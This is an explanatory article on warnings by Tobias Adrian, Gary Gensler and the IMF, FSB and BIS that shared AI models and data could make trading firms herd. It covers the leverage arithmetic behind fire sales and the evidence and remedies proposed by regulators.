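# Tobias Adrian on AI-driven herding and correlated trading

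## Procyclical markets and Gary Gensler's warning about shared AI models, to 2023

Tobias Adrian, an economist who led the International Monetary Fund's work on financial markets from 2017 to 2026, has warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could make market swings larger. Trading firms that rely on similar AI models and data may interpret news in the same way. If they then all buy or sell at once, prices move further than they would if the firms disagreed.

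Gary Gensler made much the same case earlier, in 2020 as a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and through 2023 as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator. Part of the reasoning comes from even older research on investment banks' borrowing, which Adrian did before joining the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

Adrian, a German-U.S. dual national, came to the IMF from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The IMF (2016) appointed him Financial Counsellor and Director of its Monetary and Capital Markets Department from January 3, 2017. In that post he led the IMF's twice-yearly *Global Financial Stability Report* (GFSR), and he still held the post when he spoke about AI in 2024 and wrote a blog post about it in July 2026. He has since left. Lawder reported for Reuters on June 8, 2026 that Adrian would step down on August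 31, and in September the IMF (2026) announced that it intended to appoint Isabel Schnabel from January 4, 2027. Jeffery (2026), in *The IMF’s Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks*, a Risk.net interview of November 26, calls Adrian an "IMF adviser", so he was not speaking as head of the department.

Herding means many investors making the same trade at about the same time, whether they copy one another or react alike to the same signal. Correlated trading is a broader term for different firms' tendency to trade in the same direction at the same time, whatever the cause. Two pension funds that both rebalance on the last day of the quarter make correlated trades, even though neither is watching the other. Behavior is procyclical when it reinforces the market's current direction, as when an investor sells because prices have fallen.

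Adrian's argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The convergence claim is that shared models, data and vendors make trading strategies more alike. Researchers could test it by comparing the orders of firms that use AI with those of firms that do not. The amplification claim is that when strategies are alike, firms' joint reaction makes price moves larger, which researchers could test with price data. Either claim could be true without the other. Markets crashed long before anyone traded with neural networks, and if every AI model gave a buy signal for a falling share, the firms using them would all buy and the fall would stop sooner.

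### How a small loss becomes a large sale

Amplification is the better documented half, and Adrian helped document it. In *Liquidity and Leverage* (2008), Adrian and Hyun Song Shin, who was then at Princeton University, studied how financial firms adjust their borrowing when the value of their assets changes. They wrote the first version in June 2007, just before the financial crisis began, and published the final one in the *Journal of Financial Intermediation* in 2010.

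Leverage is a firm's total assets divided by its equity, which is its assets minus its debt. A firm with securities worth 100 and debt of 90 has equity of 10 and leverage of 10. If the securities lose 1 percent, they are worth 99. The debt is still 90, so equity falls to 9 and leverage rises to 11. If the firm wants its leverage back at 10, it can hold only 90 of securities against its 9 of equity. It therefore sells 9 of securities, nine times its loss, and uses the money to pay down debt.

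In Adrian and Shin's own example, a firm's securities rise from 100 to 101, its leverage falls to 9.18, and it borrows 9 to buy more. When its holding then falls from 110 to 109, it sells 9. A firm with a leverage target of L sells L − 1 for each 1 it loses, so its sales grow quickly with leverage. Adrian and Shin note that Lehman Brothers had equity of about 4 percent of its assets in November 2005, or leverage of about 25. By the same arithmetic, a bank that kept to that ratio would sell 24 for each 1 it lost.

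This assumes that the firm's leverage target stays fixed. Adrian and Shin found that the big Wall Street firms instead had high leverage in booms and low leverage in busts. If the firm in the example loses 1 and also decides to reduce its leverage to 9 because markets look riskier, it can hold only 81 of securities and has to sell 18 instead of 9. Adrian and Shin trace such decisions to the firms' own risk models, especially Value-at-Risk, an estimate of the loss that a firm's holdings should rarely exceed. *Intermediary Leverage Cycles and Financial Stability* (Adrian and Boyarchenko, 2013) later described the same cycle in terms of volatility. Firms add leverage while markets are calm, then have to cut it sharply when volatility returns.

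The evidence comes from US data for 1963 to 2006. Households mostly do nothing when the value of their houses changes, so their leverage falls as their assets rise. Commercial banks appear to target a constant leverage ratio. The leverage of securities brokers and dealers is procyclical, meaning that it rises and falls with their total assets. Adrian and Shin then examined the regulatory filings of Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. These banks adjusted their balance sheets mainly through repos, which are short-term loans secured on securities. Changes in dealers' repos also helped to forecast changes in the VIX, an index of stock market volatility implied by option prices. Most of that forecasting power came from predicting the price that investors pay for protection against volatility, rather than volatility itself.

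A forecast does not prove cause, and Adrian and Shin claim only that the pattern is consistent with amplification. But the pattern was measured in real balance sheets, and they offer a mechanism for it. In a shorter article for the New York Fed, Adrian and Shin (2008) write that these adjustments tend to exaggerate the financial cycle. In their account, which involves neither copying nor AI, firms act alike because they follow similar rules about risk and face the same fall in prices.

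### Why it matters how alike the sellers are

One firm's sale of 9 hardly moves a large market, but a hundred firms selling in the same hour may well move it. To calculate how large their combined orders become, suppose that each of N traders places one net order, positive for buying and negative for selling. The orders average zero, and each has a standard deviation of s, which measures its typical size. Let r be the correlation between any two traders' orders, which is 0 when the orders are unrelated and 1 when they always match.

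The variance of the combined order flow is the sum of the N separate variances, Ns², plus rs² for each of the N(N − 1) ways of pairing one trader with another. The square root of that total is the standard deviation of the combined flow:

s√(N(1 + (N − 1)r))

With 100 traders and s equal to 1, the result is 10 when r is 0, because most of the buying and selling cancels out. It is about 55 when r is 0.3, and 100 when r is 1. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice between any two traders, raises the result to about 24, more than double the figure for independent traders. The formula is a textbook result used only as an illustration, and is not Adrian's.

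The N traders cannot be the whole market, because someone has to take the other side of their orders. The other side includes market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell at quoted prices) and slower investors. If the N traders' combined order is larger than these other participants will take at the current price, the price moves.

The formula does not specify whether firms are buying or selling, however, so a high r could describe a hundred buyers steadying a falling market. Leverage makes similarity dangerous, because a firm that targets a leverage ratio sells after prices fall. Suppose joint selling lowers the price by another 1 percent. The firm in the first example, which has 90 of securities left, now loses 0.9 and must sell a further 8.1. A fire sale develops in this way, as hurried selling pushes prices down and the lower prices force more selling.

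### Gensler and Bailey's five pathways

Adrian and Shin's work covers what happens once firms act alike. Gensler and Bailey (2020) argued in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* that widespread use of deep learning in finance could, over time, increase uniformity and interconnection and open gaps in regulation. Deep learning is the branch of AI that trains many-layered neural networks to find patterns in large amounts of data. Gensler was then at MIT's business school, where Lily Bailey was a research assistant. They thought the spread of deep learning could lead to a crisis through five pathways, which Vereckey summarizes in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance* as data, model design, regulation, algorithmic coordination and user interfaces.

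The convergence claim rests mainly on an argument about data. Gensler and Bailey observed that whole industries tend to settle on a few important datasets. Their example was traffic data, where Google dominates through Google Maps, Google Earth and Waze. They wrote that models that learn from the same dataset are likely to produce "highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep", resulting in crowding and herding. Training adjusts a model until its predictions fit past data as closely as possible, so two firms that train similar networks on the same data toward the same goal will tend to find the same patterns and make the same mistakes.

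Gensler and Bailey cited the 2008 crisis in their discussion of model design. Much of the financial industry had relied on three rating agencies, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, to judge the safety of collateralized debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of loans. When a few widely shared opinions are wrong, everyone who relied on them is wrong at the same time. This is the paper's most telling example of the danger of shared judgment, but it is an analogy, since the agencies did not use deep learning to produce their ratings. Gensler and Bailey also thought that the sensitivity of deep learning models could make rare, extreme events more prominent.

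A separate worry is coordination between models at different firms, which might communicate as each tries to improve its own results and end up executing the same strategies. Supervisors might not detect this until afterward, because they cannot easily explain the models' inputs and outputs. User interfaces could also lead customers, rather than traders, to herd. If many banks and brokers use much the same chatbot to give investment advice, their clients may all move into or out of the same kind of asset, even if every trading desk has its own strategy.

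Gensler and Bailey's concern about regulation has less to do with herding. They expected lightly regulated financial technology startups to adopt deep learning faster than large regulated institutions, and faster than small local ones that could not afford to build it. Some activities might then move to firms that regulators watch less closely.

Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) describes two remedies. Regulators could make financial institutions hold more capital when they use AI tools, or they could require a check of AI results against an older, simpler linear model whose workings people can explain. More capital would reduce leverage, and with it the size of forced sales. A firm with equity of 20 against assets of 100 has leverage of 5, and to keep it there sells 4 for each 1 it loses, compared with 9 at leverage of 10. That would reduce amplification,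 but the firms' models would remain as similar as before. The check against a linear model might catch a strange result at one firm, but it would not reveal that ten firms had the same model. If they all used the same linear model for the check, it could even make their decisions more similar.

### Gensler's warnings as SEC chair

In a July 2023 speech at the National Press Club in Washington (*SEC Chair Gensler Speaks About the Financial Risks of Artificial Intelligence*), Gensler, now SEC chair, said that recent advances in generative AI made the problems described in the 2020 paper more likely. He now put more emphasis on the base model, a large general-purpose model on which other companies build their own applications. Building a base model takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, which favors large companies. The applications also send data back, which improves the base model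 and strengthens its lead. Gensler therefore saw a real possibility that one or a handful of AI platforms would dominate.

Gensler said firms might herd, making similar decisions "because they are getting the same signal from a base model ...". He called the likely result "monocultures", a farming term for growing a single crop, which leaves a field vulnerable to a single disease. He added that AI might play a central role in the "after-action reports" of a future financial crisis.

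Gensler went further that autumn. In an October 2023 interview with the *Financial Times*, he called it "nearly unavoidable" that AI would trigger a financial crisis within a decade unless regulators acted quickly. He had no new measurements to support the stronger wording. In his July speech and December remarks, he did not say how many firms shared a model or how similar their trades had become, and he relied on words like "may" and "could" in both. His 2023 statements add little evidence to the 2020 paper, but in them he explained more clearly why ordinary supervision might miss the problem.

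Gensler gave that account most directly on December 14, 2023, to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the US financial regulators. In the SEC's *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023), he pointed out that the member agencies generally regulate particular entities or activities. Their guidance on model risk also deals mainly with risks to one firm at a time. But banks, brokers and funds that answer to different agencies can all depend on the same AI model or data supplier.

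If ten firms use models that are versions of one product, each firm could pass an examination because its model is accurate, well documented and properly supervised. No single examination would reveal the shared product, because each examiner sees only one firm. Gensler thought regulators should update the guidance for individual firms, but that this would not be enough. He called for "macro-prudential" measures, or rules aimed at the stability of the whole system. He did not say in either speech what those measures should be.

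### Do trading firms want to be alike?

The most serious objection to the monoculture argument is that trading firms have an incentive to differ from one another. A profitable signal loses its value as more firms trade on it, because their buying pushes the price up to the level the signal predicted. Firms therefore have good reason to look for data that others lack and to keep their methods secret. Most do not hand their trading decisions to one shared model, which would give them the same advice as their rivals.

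Gensler's reply is that a firm can build original products and still depend on the same models or data as other firms. In both his July and December speeches, he noted that established companies as well as startups were already building applications on base models, so size alone does not protect a firm from this dependence. Two large banks might write their own trading software but use the same base model to interpret company news, or get the underlying data from the same supplier.

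The reply shows that convergence is possible, but not how much it affects trades. Two firms that receive the same reading of a central bank statement may hold different positions, trade over different horizons and have different loss limits, so one may sell while the other does nothing. The formula for combined orders depends on the correlation between trades. A shared supplier is one possible cause of that correlation, but its presence does not establish how strong the correlation is.

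Competition encourages variety in trading strategies more than in risk management, though. A trader gains by finding an idea that nobody else has, while a risk manager gains very little by measuring risk in an unusual way and may have trouble explaining it to a supervisor. In Adrian and Shin's account, risk management causes the forced selling, so firms with quite different trading ideas could still end up selling together. If AI does make finance more uniform, it seems likelier to do so through the tools firms use to decide when to cut their positions than through the strategies they compete on.

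### The SEC's proposal on predictive analytics

The AI rule that the SEC proposed under Gensler in July 2023 addressed a different problem. As Vereckey notes, it concerned conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive data analytics, software that forecasts how individual customers will behave. Gensler had warned in his July speech that a broker's AI system might work partly for the broker's benefit when selecting what to show a customer, for instance by encouraging trades that earn the firm money and do the customer no good. The proposal would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate such conflicts or neutralize their effects.

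A rule of that kind protects each firm's customers, but a hundred brokers could all use systems that put their customers first and still recommend selling the same shares on the same morning. Gensler left the SEC in January 2025, and in June 2025, under his successor Paul Atkins, the commission formally withdrew the proposal along with other unfinished rules from Gensler's years.

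## Adrian's 2024 speech and the IMF's report on AI in capital markets

The IMF took up the subject in 2024, while Gensler was still at the SEC. On May 30 Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's second-in-command, warned that a downturn could turn into a full-blown crisis unless the risks of AI were addressed, as Ma reported in *IMF official delivers stark warning on AI’s potential* (2024). Adrian gave a speech on AI and financial markets that September, and the IMF published a long chapter on the same subject in October. The chapter has far more about herding than the speech, and some of that material is the opinion of market participants whom IMF staff consulted.

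### The speech in Shanghai

In *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Financial Markets and Financial Stability*, a speech at the Bund Summit in Shanghai on September 6, 2024, Adrian described three areas in which AI affects markets. The first is efficiency, as generative AI speeds up work that firms already do, from back-office processing to research.

Adrian called the second area evolutionary improvement. Leading investment firms had used machine learning for at least ten years, and it already played a large part in high-speed trading. Language models now also let investors quickly analyze text, such as an earnings release or the legal terms of a bond. He expected this to bring quantitative investors into less liquid markets, such as corporate debt and emerging markets.

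The third area is revolutionary transformation, in which AI systems would devise and carry out trades without human oversight. This still seemed far off to Adrian. Market participants were uncomfortable with the idea and wanted people to stay in charge for regulatory, risk-management, liability and ethical reasons.

Adrian was fairly optimistic about stability. Technology had often dampened volatility in times of stress, and he thought AI would probably continue that trend. He worried most that AI could make prices move faster and further than anyone had planned for, so that firms and regulators would have to reconsider leverage and margin, the collateral that traders post against possible losses. He also expected AI to increase the importance of hedge funds and other nonbanks, which supervisors know less about. He noted that a handful of companies provide critical AI services, which would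 matter most in a major outage. An outage could hit many firms at once, even if they had never traded alike.

Adrian came closest to the idea of herding when he discussed August 5, 2024, a day of heavy selling in Japanese and US shares. Sophisticated hedge funds reportedly made the turmoil worse by acting at once, after their algorithms spotted clear downward trends and volatility spiked. He compared the episode to the "flash crash" in US shares in May 2010 and the "flash rally" in US Treasury bonds in October 2014. The August example is one of correlated trading by machines, but the IMF's published outline of the speech does not contain the word "herding" or anything about the funds sharing a model or a data supplier.

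An IMF account republished by interest.co.nz gives a simpler explanation for what happened in August. Many investors had made leveraged carry trades, borrowing cheaply in yen to buy assets elsewhere. The yen rose after the Bank of Japan raised interest rates in late July and a weak US jobs report followed, and investors hurried to unwind these trades. Japan's Nikkei index fell 12 percent, its largest one-day drop since 1987. Higher volatility then triggered risk limits at some hedge funds and momentum traders, who sold more. At a press briefing with Adrian in October, officials also cited the episode as an example of forced deleveraging, according to the IMF's *Transcript of Global Financial Stability Report October 2024 Press Briefing* (2024). They noted that longer-term investors soon bought and prices rebounded.

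The August sell-off is good evidence for the amplification claim, and it fits the cycle of losses and forced sales that Adrian and Shin described in 2008. It is weak evidence for the convergence claim, because funds with similar trades and similar risk limits would have sold together whether or not they used AI.

### Who wrote the chapter, and whom they asked

Chapter 3 of the IMF's October 2024 GFSR covers AI. Nassira Abbas, Dirk Jan Grolleman and Benjamin Mosk led the work, with Gabriela Elizabeth Conde Vitureira, Mohamed Diaby, Gonzalo Fernandez Dionis, Andrew Ferrante, Johannes Kramer, Xiang-Li Lim, Puja Singh and Richard Stobo. Charles Cohen and Jason Wu oversaw it. Adrian is not a listed author, but he headed the department responsible for the GFSR and spoke at the chapter's launch, which the Institute of International Finance (IIF) hosted.

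IMF staff held many meetings with banks, asset managers, AI vendors, academics, rating agencies and firms that run market infrastructure. They received detailed answers from 27 of these stakeholders, all directly involved in AI, and separately consulted ten market supervisors. Participants named herding and market concentration as a key risk, and infrastructure providers, asset managers and academics were the most concerned. Participants thought the risk would be especially serious if firms came to derive most of their strategies from open-source AI, trained on similar data from the same vendors.

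This statement from the participants is the chapter's clearest version of the convergence claim. Twenty-seven informed people can identify a plausible danger, but their answers are expectations about the future, and such a small group cannot show how common shared models are. Their mention of open-source AI adds to Gensler's account, which centered on a few dominant platforms. The staff observe that the growing number of open-source models may weaken the largest developers' hold on the market. But if hundreds of firms started from the same free model, they could become more alike even as vendor concentration fell.

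### From a shock to a fire sale

The IMF staff think AI could widen the range of investors' strategies in calm markets by helping them find new trading opportunities. That variety would make the market more resilient.

But AI could also encourage borrowing in calm markets. As better algorithms compete for the same opportunities, each trade earns less, and firms might use more leverage to keep up their returns. As a hypothetical example, suppose a fund earns 2 percent on its assets and has leverage of 5. Ignoring the cost of borrowing, it earns 10 percent on its equity. If competition cuts the return on assets to 1 percent, the fund needs leverage of 10 to earn the same return on equity. This would make it more fragile, because with a fixed leverage target it would have to sell more than twice as much after each loss.

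The staff warn that in a shock, models could all move money into safe assets at the same time, creating a "self-fulfilling spiral of fire sales". They did not test whether models that usually trade differently would start to trade alike. One plausible reason they might is that investors can make money in many ways but have only a few safe assets to move into during a panic, mainly cash and government bonds.

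Some models might stop trading altogether. Firms often program their algorithms to cut positions or shut down when volatility is high, particularly if the price movements are new to the algorithm. In a Dutch survey of energy traders that the staff cite, 14 of 15 limited the size of their algorithms' positions and 13 had price limits. Such limits protect the firm that sets them, but if many firms reach their limits together, the algorithms that had been offering to buy stop doing so just when others need to sell, and people have to take over a very large number of trades.

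Shutdowns can deepen a fall in price even if nobody sells more than before. If buyers absorb 50 units for each 1 percent drop in price, sales of 100 units lower the price by 2 percent. If half of those buyers switch off, the same sales lower it by 4 percent.

The staff also described a better outcome, in which AI-driven algorithms might keep working in a wider range of conditions than older ones and help firms manage leverage more promptly. Because AI's use in algorithmic trading was so new, they called its overall effect on stability "highly uncertain".

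### The market data

A few exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are investment funds whose shares trade on an exchange, use AI to choose their holdings and weights. Abbas, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile*, an IMF blog post of October 15, report that these AI-driven ETFs turn over their holdings about once a month. A typical actively managed equity ETF takes well over a year to do so.

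These ETFs together held less than $1 billion in assets, so they are weak evidence about the wider market. In a footnote, the staff also cite a contrary result from Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren, who found in 2022 that AI-powered mutual funds did better than funds run by people, partly because they traded less. High turnover may therefore be a feature of these particular ETFs rather than of AI.

Three AI-driven ETFs increased their turnover during the market turmoil of March 2020. In the chapter, the staff treat this as some evidence of procyclical trading, and Abbas and colleagues write that it suggests a potential for "herd-like selling". The data don't support that inference, because gross turnover counts purchases as well as sales. If one fund sells airline stocks to buy software stocks while another does the reverse, both have high turnover, but their trades cancel out. The staff also plotted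 the three funds against the VIX volatility index rather than against funds run by people, whose managers may also have traded more that month.

Turnover measures only how much a fund trades, so a proper test of the convergence claim would compare what the funds bought and sold. If AI-run funds bought and sold the same shares in the same weeks more often than other funds with similar aims did, that would support the claim.

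The staff also studied how quickly share prices respond to the minutes of Federal Reserve meetings, which are long and complicated. They measured the S&P 500 index's move in the first 45 seconds as a share of its move after 15 minutes. They included only releases after which the index had moved more than 0.2 percent at the 15-minute mark. This left 15 releases before and 15 after the 2017 publication of the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

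Abbas and colleagues report that after 2017, price moves as early as 15 seconds after a release were a better guide to where prices would be 15 minutes later. Before then, the early and later moves had seemed unrelated. But with so few releases, a handful of unusual ones could affect the result. The 2017 cutoff is also the date of a research paper, not when traders began using language models, and other trading technology changed over the same years.

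Even if language models caused the change, it would show only that prices react faster. One quick trader who understood the minutes correctly could produce the same pattern as a hundred traders using the same model. Adrian treated faster analysis of Federal Reserve statements as a possible gain in efficiency when the finance professor Itay Goldstein interviewed him for Knowledge at Wharton that November.

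The staff used data from US stock exchanges to examine the part of the mechanism in which algorithms withdraw from the market. High-frequency traders constantly post and cancel orders, so a high cancellation rate is a rough sign that they are active. The staff found that cancellations fall relative to completed trades as expected volatility rises. Hidden orders, which large investors use to avoid moving the price when liquidity is scarce, also become more common. Both patterns are consistent with algorithmic traders pulling back under stress.

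But the cancellation rate could also fall because trading usually picks up in volatile markets, and the rate is the ratio of cancellations to trades. If trades double from 100 to 200 while cancellations stay at 2,000, the rate falls from 20 to 10 even though high-frequency traders have not withdrawn. The data also cover algorithmic trading in general, most of which may not involve recent AI, but participants told the staff that AI-driven strategies have the same kinds of shutdown rules.

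The staff examined five-minute returns for 235 US stocks from 2007 to 2024, looking for jumps in a single stock that did not coincide with a jump in a large fund tracking the S&P 500. Such jumps have become less frequent, perhaps because algorithmic trading has made it easier to buy and sell. This is evidence against the idea that faster machines always make prices more erratic. But the measure excludes jumps that a stock shares with the whole market, which are the kind that joint selling would produce.

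### Why the staff thought the risks were contained

IMF staff concluded in October 2024 that AI's risks to financial stability "appear contained", because its use in capital markets was still fairly new. Most firms were extending their existing methods, often by feeding an AI model's output into a system in which a person might make the final decision. The staff regarded more significant changes as a medium- to long-term concern.

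Market participants expected firms to use sophisticated AI more in trading and investment within three to five years, with people still involved, especially in large decisions. According to Abbas and colleagues, AI featured in 19 percent of patent applications related to algorithmic trading in 2017 and in more than half each year from 2020. Patent applications are only a rough guide to adoption, since a firm may never use what it tries to patent.

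The IMF has since put AI among its main concerns, but for a different reason. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, name an AI-driven market correction as one of three growing risks. They mean that the prices of assets linked to the AI industry could fall if investment and profits disappoint, which could happen even if AI made no trades.

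### Remedies, and the comparison with Gensler

The staff first propose that regulators and exchanges consider recalibrating circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price move, because AI could change how fast such moves develop. They caution that badly designed circuit breakers can worsen volatility. They also suggest testing algorithms in controlled environments to learn how they behave in extreme conditions.

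The staff also recommend that regulators review initial margins in calm times and make margin models less procyclical. A trader who must put up 10 percent of a position's value can hold a position worth ten times their own money. If the requirement rose to 20 percent during a crisis, a trader who had borrowed up to the old limit would have to find more cash or sell half the position.

Two other proposals would give supervisors better information. Large traders, including nonbanks, would have to identify themselves and provide details of their activity. Financial institutions would regularly map the data, models and technology on which their AI depends, including what they share with others. The staff note that existing rules require firms to assess the combined effects of their models, but not to assess their data dependencies jointly. The staff also want the definition of a critical service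 provider to be broad enough to cover widespread use of the same AI models.

Much of this resembles Gensler's argument, but the chapter cites Gensler and Bailey's 2020 paper for the narrower point that a dataset may not cover a complete financial cycle. A model trained only on years of rising prices may fail in a crash. If many firms train on the same short history, their models could fail together, though the staff do not draw that conclusion from the paper.

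Gensler traced the danger mainly to a few base models and data aggregators that would give many firms the same signal. The IMF staff put more weight on how leverage, speed and automatic shutdowns then turn similar reactions into a crash. They treat a shared supplier partly as a separate problem, since its failure could disrupt markets much as the failure of a clearing house would.

Adrian and the IMF were also much less certain than Gensler, who in 2023 had expected a crisis within a decade unless regulators acted quickly. When Goldstein asked Adrian whether AI might cause the next financial crisis, Adrian replied that it was "a little bit too early to say", and pointed to better regulation of banks, insurers and funds since the last one. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview, he talked mostly about models that nobody fully understands, and about financial firms' reliance on technology companies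 that had not built those models with finance in mind. He did not raise herding. He worried that an outside model might suit trading badly, whereas Gensler feared that everyone would use the same one.

The two timetables are easier to reconcile, because a risk that is small in 2024 can still cause a crisis by 2033. The staff's three-to-five-year horizon for wider adoption also falls within the decade Gensler gave for a crisis.

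The IMF staff proposed more specific remedies than Gensler, who had not defined his system-wide rules. The proposed maps would help with the gap he had identified in firm-by-firm supervision, because a supervisor who collected every firm's map could see which firms shared a supplier. The maps would not show whether those firms were likely to sell together. The reports from large traders could be more useful for that, if they were detailed enough to show which firms were buying and selling the same assets at the same time.

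## How the FSB and the BIS assess the same risk

In November 2024, a month after the IMF's chapter appeared, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its own assessment, *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The FSB coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, but its decisions do not bind them. It named four weaknesses that AI could worsen: dependence on a few suppliers, "market correlations", cyberattacks, and models and data that firms do not properly understand. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, had warned about herding in June 2024. Neither body measured how similar AI-assisted trades are, and the FSB has since found that most regulators have little data on this.

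### Why firms might end up with the same model

The FSB's "market correlations" category combines the convergence and amplification claims. If many firms use the same AI models and data, their trading, lending and pricing could become more alike, which could amplify market stress and make it harder to find buyers in a downturn.

The FSB gives four reasons why firms might come to use the same models and data. Firms may copy one another's choices, which is the only one of the four that the FSB calls "herding". A model may improve as more people use it, so that the most popular one is also the best. Only a few models and datasets may work well enough. And developers may not disclose their training data, so firms can depend on the same sources without knowing it.

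That last possibility weakens the objection that trading firms have good reason to differ. Two funds might deliberately buy competing products and still get models that learned from much the same material. The FSB notes that financial firms rarely train large language models from scratch, because of the cost. They usually adapt one that a technology company has already trained. Most of these models share an underlying architecture, and many learned partly from the same collections of web pages.

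The FSB also considers risks outside trading. Lenders with similar credit models could all turn away the same borrowers, and insurers could misprice the same risks. A shock to firms that share a model could affect them as if they were one institution. Companies increasingly use semi-automated services to manage their cash, and if those services react to the same news about a bank, many large depositors could withdraw their money at the same time. The FSB adds that models calibrated to similar risk-management standards may produce similar risk estimates and make markets more procyclical. Adrian and Shin found a similar pattern at investment banks before 2008.

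The FSB expects language models to have a minimal effect on market correlations if firms mostly use them to draft documents and look up information, but the effect could be significant if firms use them widely to develop investment strategies and manage risk. In 2024 most uses of AI in finance were for internal operations and regulatory compliance. AI could also make markets more varied by helping investment firms build customized strategies and making it easier for new investors to enter. The FSB does not estimate which effect is larger.

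### When a supplier fails, and when its model works

The FSB treats vendor concentration and market correlations as separate vulnerabilities. Suppose ten brokers use one company's model to interpret the news. An outage at the company would stop all ten from doing work that depends on the model. But even when the service is working properly, all ten may sell bonds if the model classifies a central bank statement as bad for bonds, and the supplier would have no fault to repair.

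The two problems also need different remedies. A broker can prepare for an outage by arranging a backup supplier. But a backup model trained on the same data may produce the same advice, so the ten brokers would still sell together. A hundred funds that rent computing power from one cloud company would all be exposed to an outage, but they could still follow different trading strategies.

The categories overlap where suppliers provide models or data rather than chips or computing power. The FSB says that a shortage of suppliers could leave firms with few models to choose from.

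### What regulators can measure

South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, asked the FSB to examine how regulators could track these risks. The resulting report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), draws on a survey of FSB members that received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. A large majority collected data on the use of AI, but only a few collected data on market correlations. Some of those asked firms to rank herding against other risks from AI, which gives regulators the firms' opinions rather than measurements. Fewer than half of the respondents collected AI data every year, and none collected it more often.

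The FSB says direct indicators of AI-driven correlation, such as a measure of how AI models interact or stress test results, are not available. It suggests three indirect indicators instead.

Regulators could count how many firms use each popular pre-trained model, and record the models' features and training data. This would show where firms might be alike, but not how alike their trades are. Suppose 100 firms use the same model, and its output accounts for 5 percent of the variance in each firm's orders, with the rest unrelated across firms. The correlation between any two firms' orders is then 0.05. The combined order flow of all 100 firms has a standard deviation of about 24 by the formula given earlier, compared with 10 for independent traders. If the model accounts for 30 percent of the variance, the standard deviation rises to about 55, even though the regulator would still count 100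 users.

The FSB found that when firms modify a supplier's model, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own, so counts of third-party models could be wrong. Regulators also know less about AI at lightly regulated firms, which include many hedge funds.

Another approach is to look for statistical links between AI adoption and the volatility or correlation of asset prices. Cause is hard to establish this way, because if traders adopt AI faster in markets that are already volatile, AI use and volatility will rise together even if AI has no effect. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao that partly avoids this problem by studying ChatGPT outages. They found robust associations between the outages and trading volume, the variance of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices.

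An outage is a useful natural experiment because it usually has nothing to do with that day's market news. If trading changes when ChatGPT goes down, some investors were probably relying on it, but they may have used it to reach different conclusions. Supporting the convergence claim would require evidence that their orders were more one-sided while the service was working.

The third indicator is how much autonomy AI models have in important markets. The FSB reasons that correlated trading is more likely if no person can intervene. However, autonomy may be a better measure of how fast funds trade than of how similarly they trade, since two fully automated funds with opposite strategies would trade against each other.

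The FSB concluded in 2025 that there was "still little empirical evidence" that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes. Few regulators collect the relevant data, so this lack of evidence is only weak evidence that the risk is small.

### The BIS and its economists

*Intelligent financial system*, a BIS working paper by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024), examines how AI could change financial intermediation, insurance, asset management and payments, and includes herding through common models, data and algorithms among the risks. The BIS publishes some work in its own name and some as the views of individual economists, and this paper carries the usual notice that its views are the authors' own. Of the five authors, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and Vatsala Shreeti worked at the BIS, while Anton Korinek was at the University of Virginia and Merlin Stein at Oxford.

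*Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024), a chapter of the BIS's Annual Economic Report, is better evidence of the institution's position. According to Banking Exchange's *BIS Urges Central Banks to Keep Pace with AI*, the BIS warned in the report that AI could amplify existing dangers such as herding, runs and fire sales.

Hyun Song Shin, then the BIS's head of research, had written the 2008 work on leverage with Adrian. PYMNTS, in *BIS: Central Banks See Opportunities and Challenges From AI*, quotes Shin as saying that "reliance on the same handful of algorithms could amplify procyclicality and market volatility". He thought it could do so by worsening herding, runs and fire sales, and by leading firms to hoard cash. This was a warning rather than a finding, but shared algorithms would give firms another reason to sell together, besides the similar risk rules in the 2008 work.

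The BIS also reported a survey in which 75 percent of respondents completely or partly agreed that generative AI would bring more benefits than risks. That survey covered cybersecurity, so it does not show whether central banks are worried about herding.

BIS economists have continued to raise the subject. In *Inteligencia artificial y estabilidad financiera*, Gambacorta (2026) lists "model herding" as a vulnerability within finance, alongside hallucinations, alignment failures and cyber threats. He published the paper in January under his own name, so it does not establish a new BIS position.

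### The FSB's advice to firms in 2026

The FSB's main publication on AI in 2026 advises individual firms. The FSB put 12 "sound practices" out for consultation in June and published the final version on October 15. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists all 12, which include testing AI systems, keeping people in charge of them, and managing dependence on outside suppliers, including concentration in the supply chain. None of the 12 headings concerns whether a firm's trades resemble those of other firms.

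On its consultation page, the FSB (2026) said that responsible adoption reduces risks to financial stability. That is reasonable for risks that begin inside one firm. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) describes an FSB case study in which a large bank built a machine-learning model for trading. In tests, the model did not consistently beat the bank's existing one, and its training data did not represent live conditions well. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. Such tests can keep a poor model out of the market, but they would not reveal that a good model was similar to those of the bank's competitors.

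Better Markets, a US advocacy group, made this objection in its consultation response, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It argued that the FSB's consultation report acknowledged herding but treated it mainly as a byproduct of shared suppliers. Better Markets wanted the FSB to say that good practice at each firm is not enough, and that supervisors must monitor the concentration of models and strategies across the sector.

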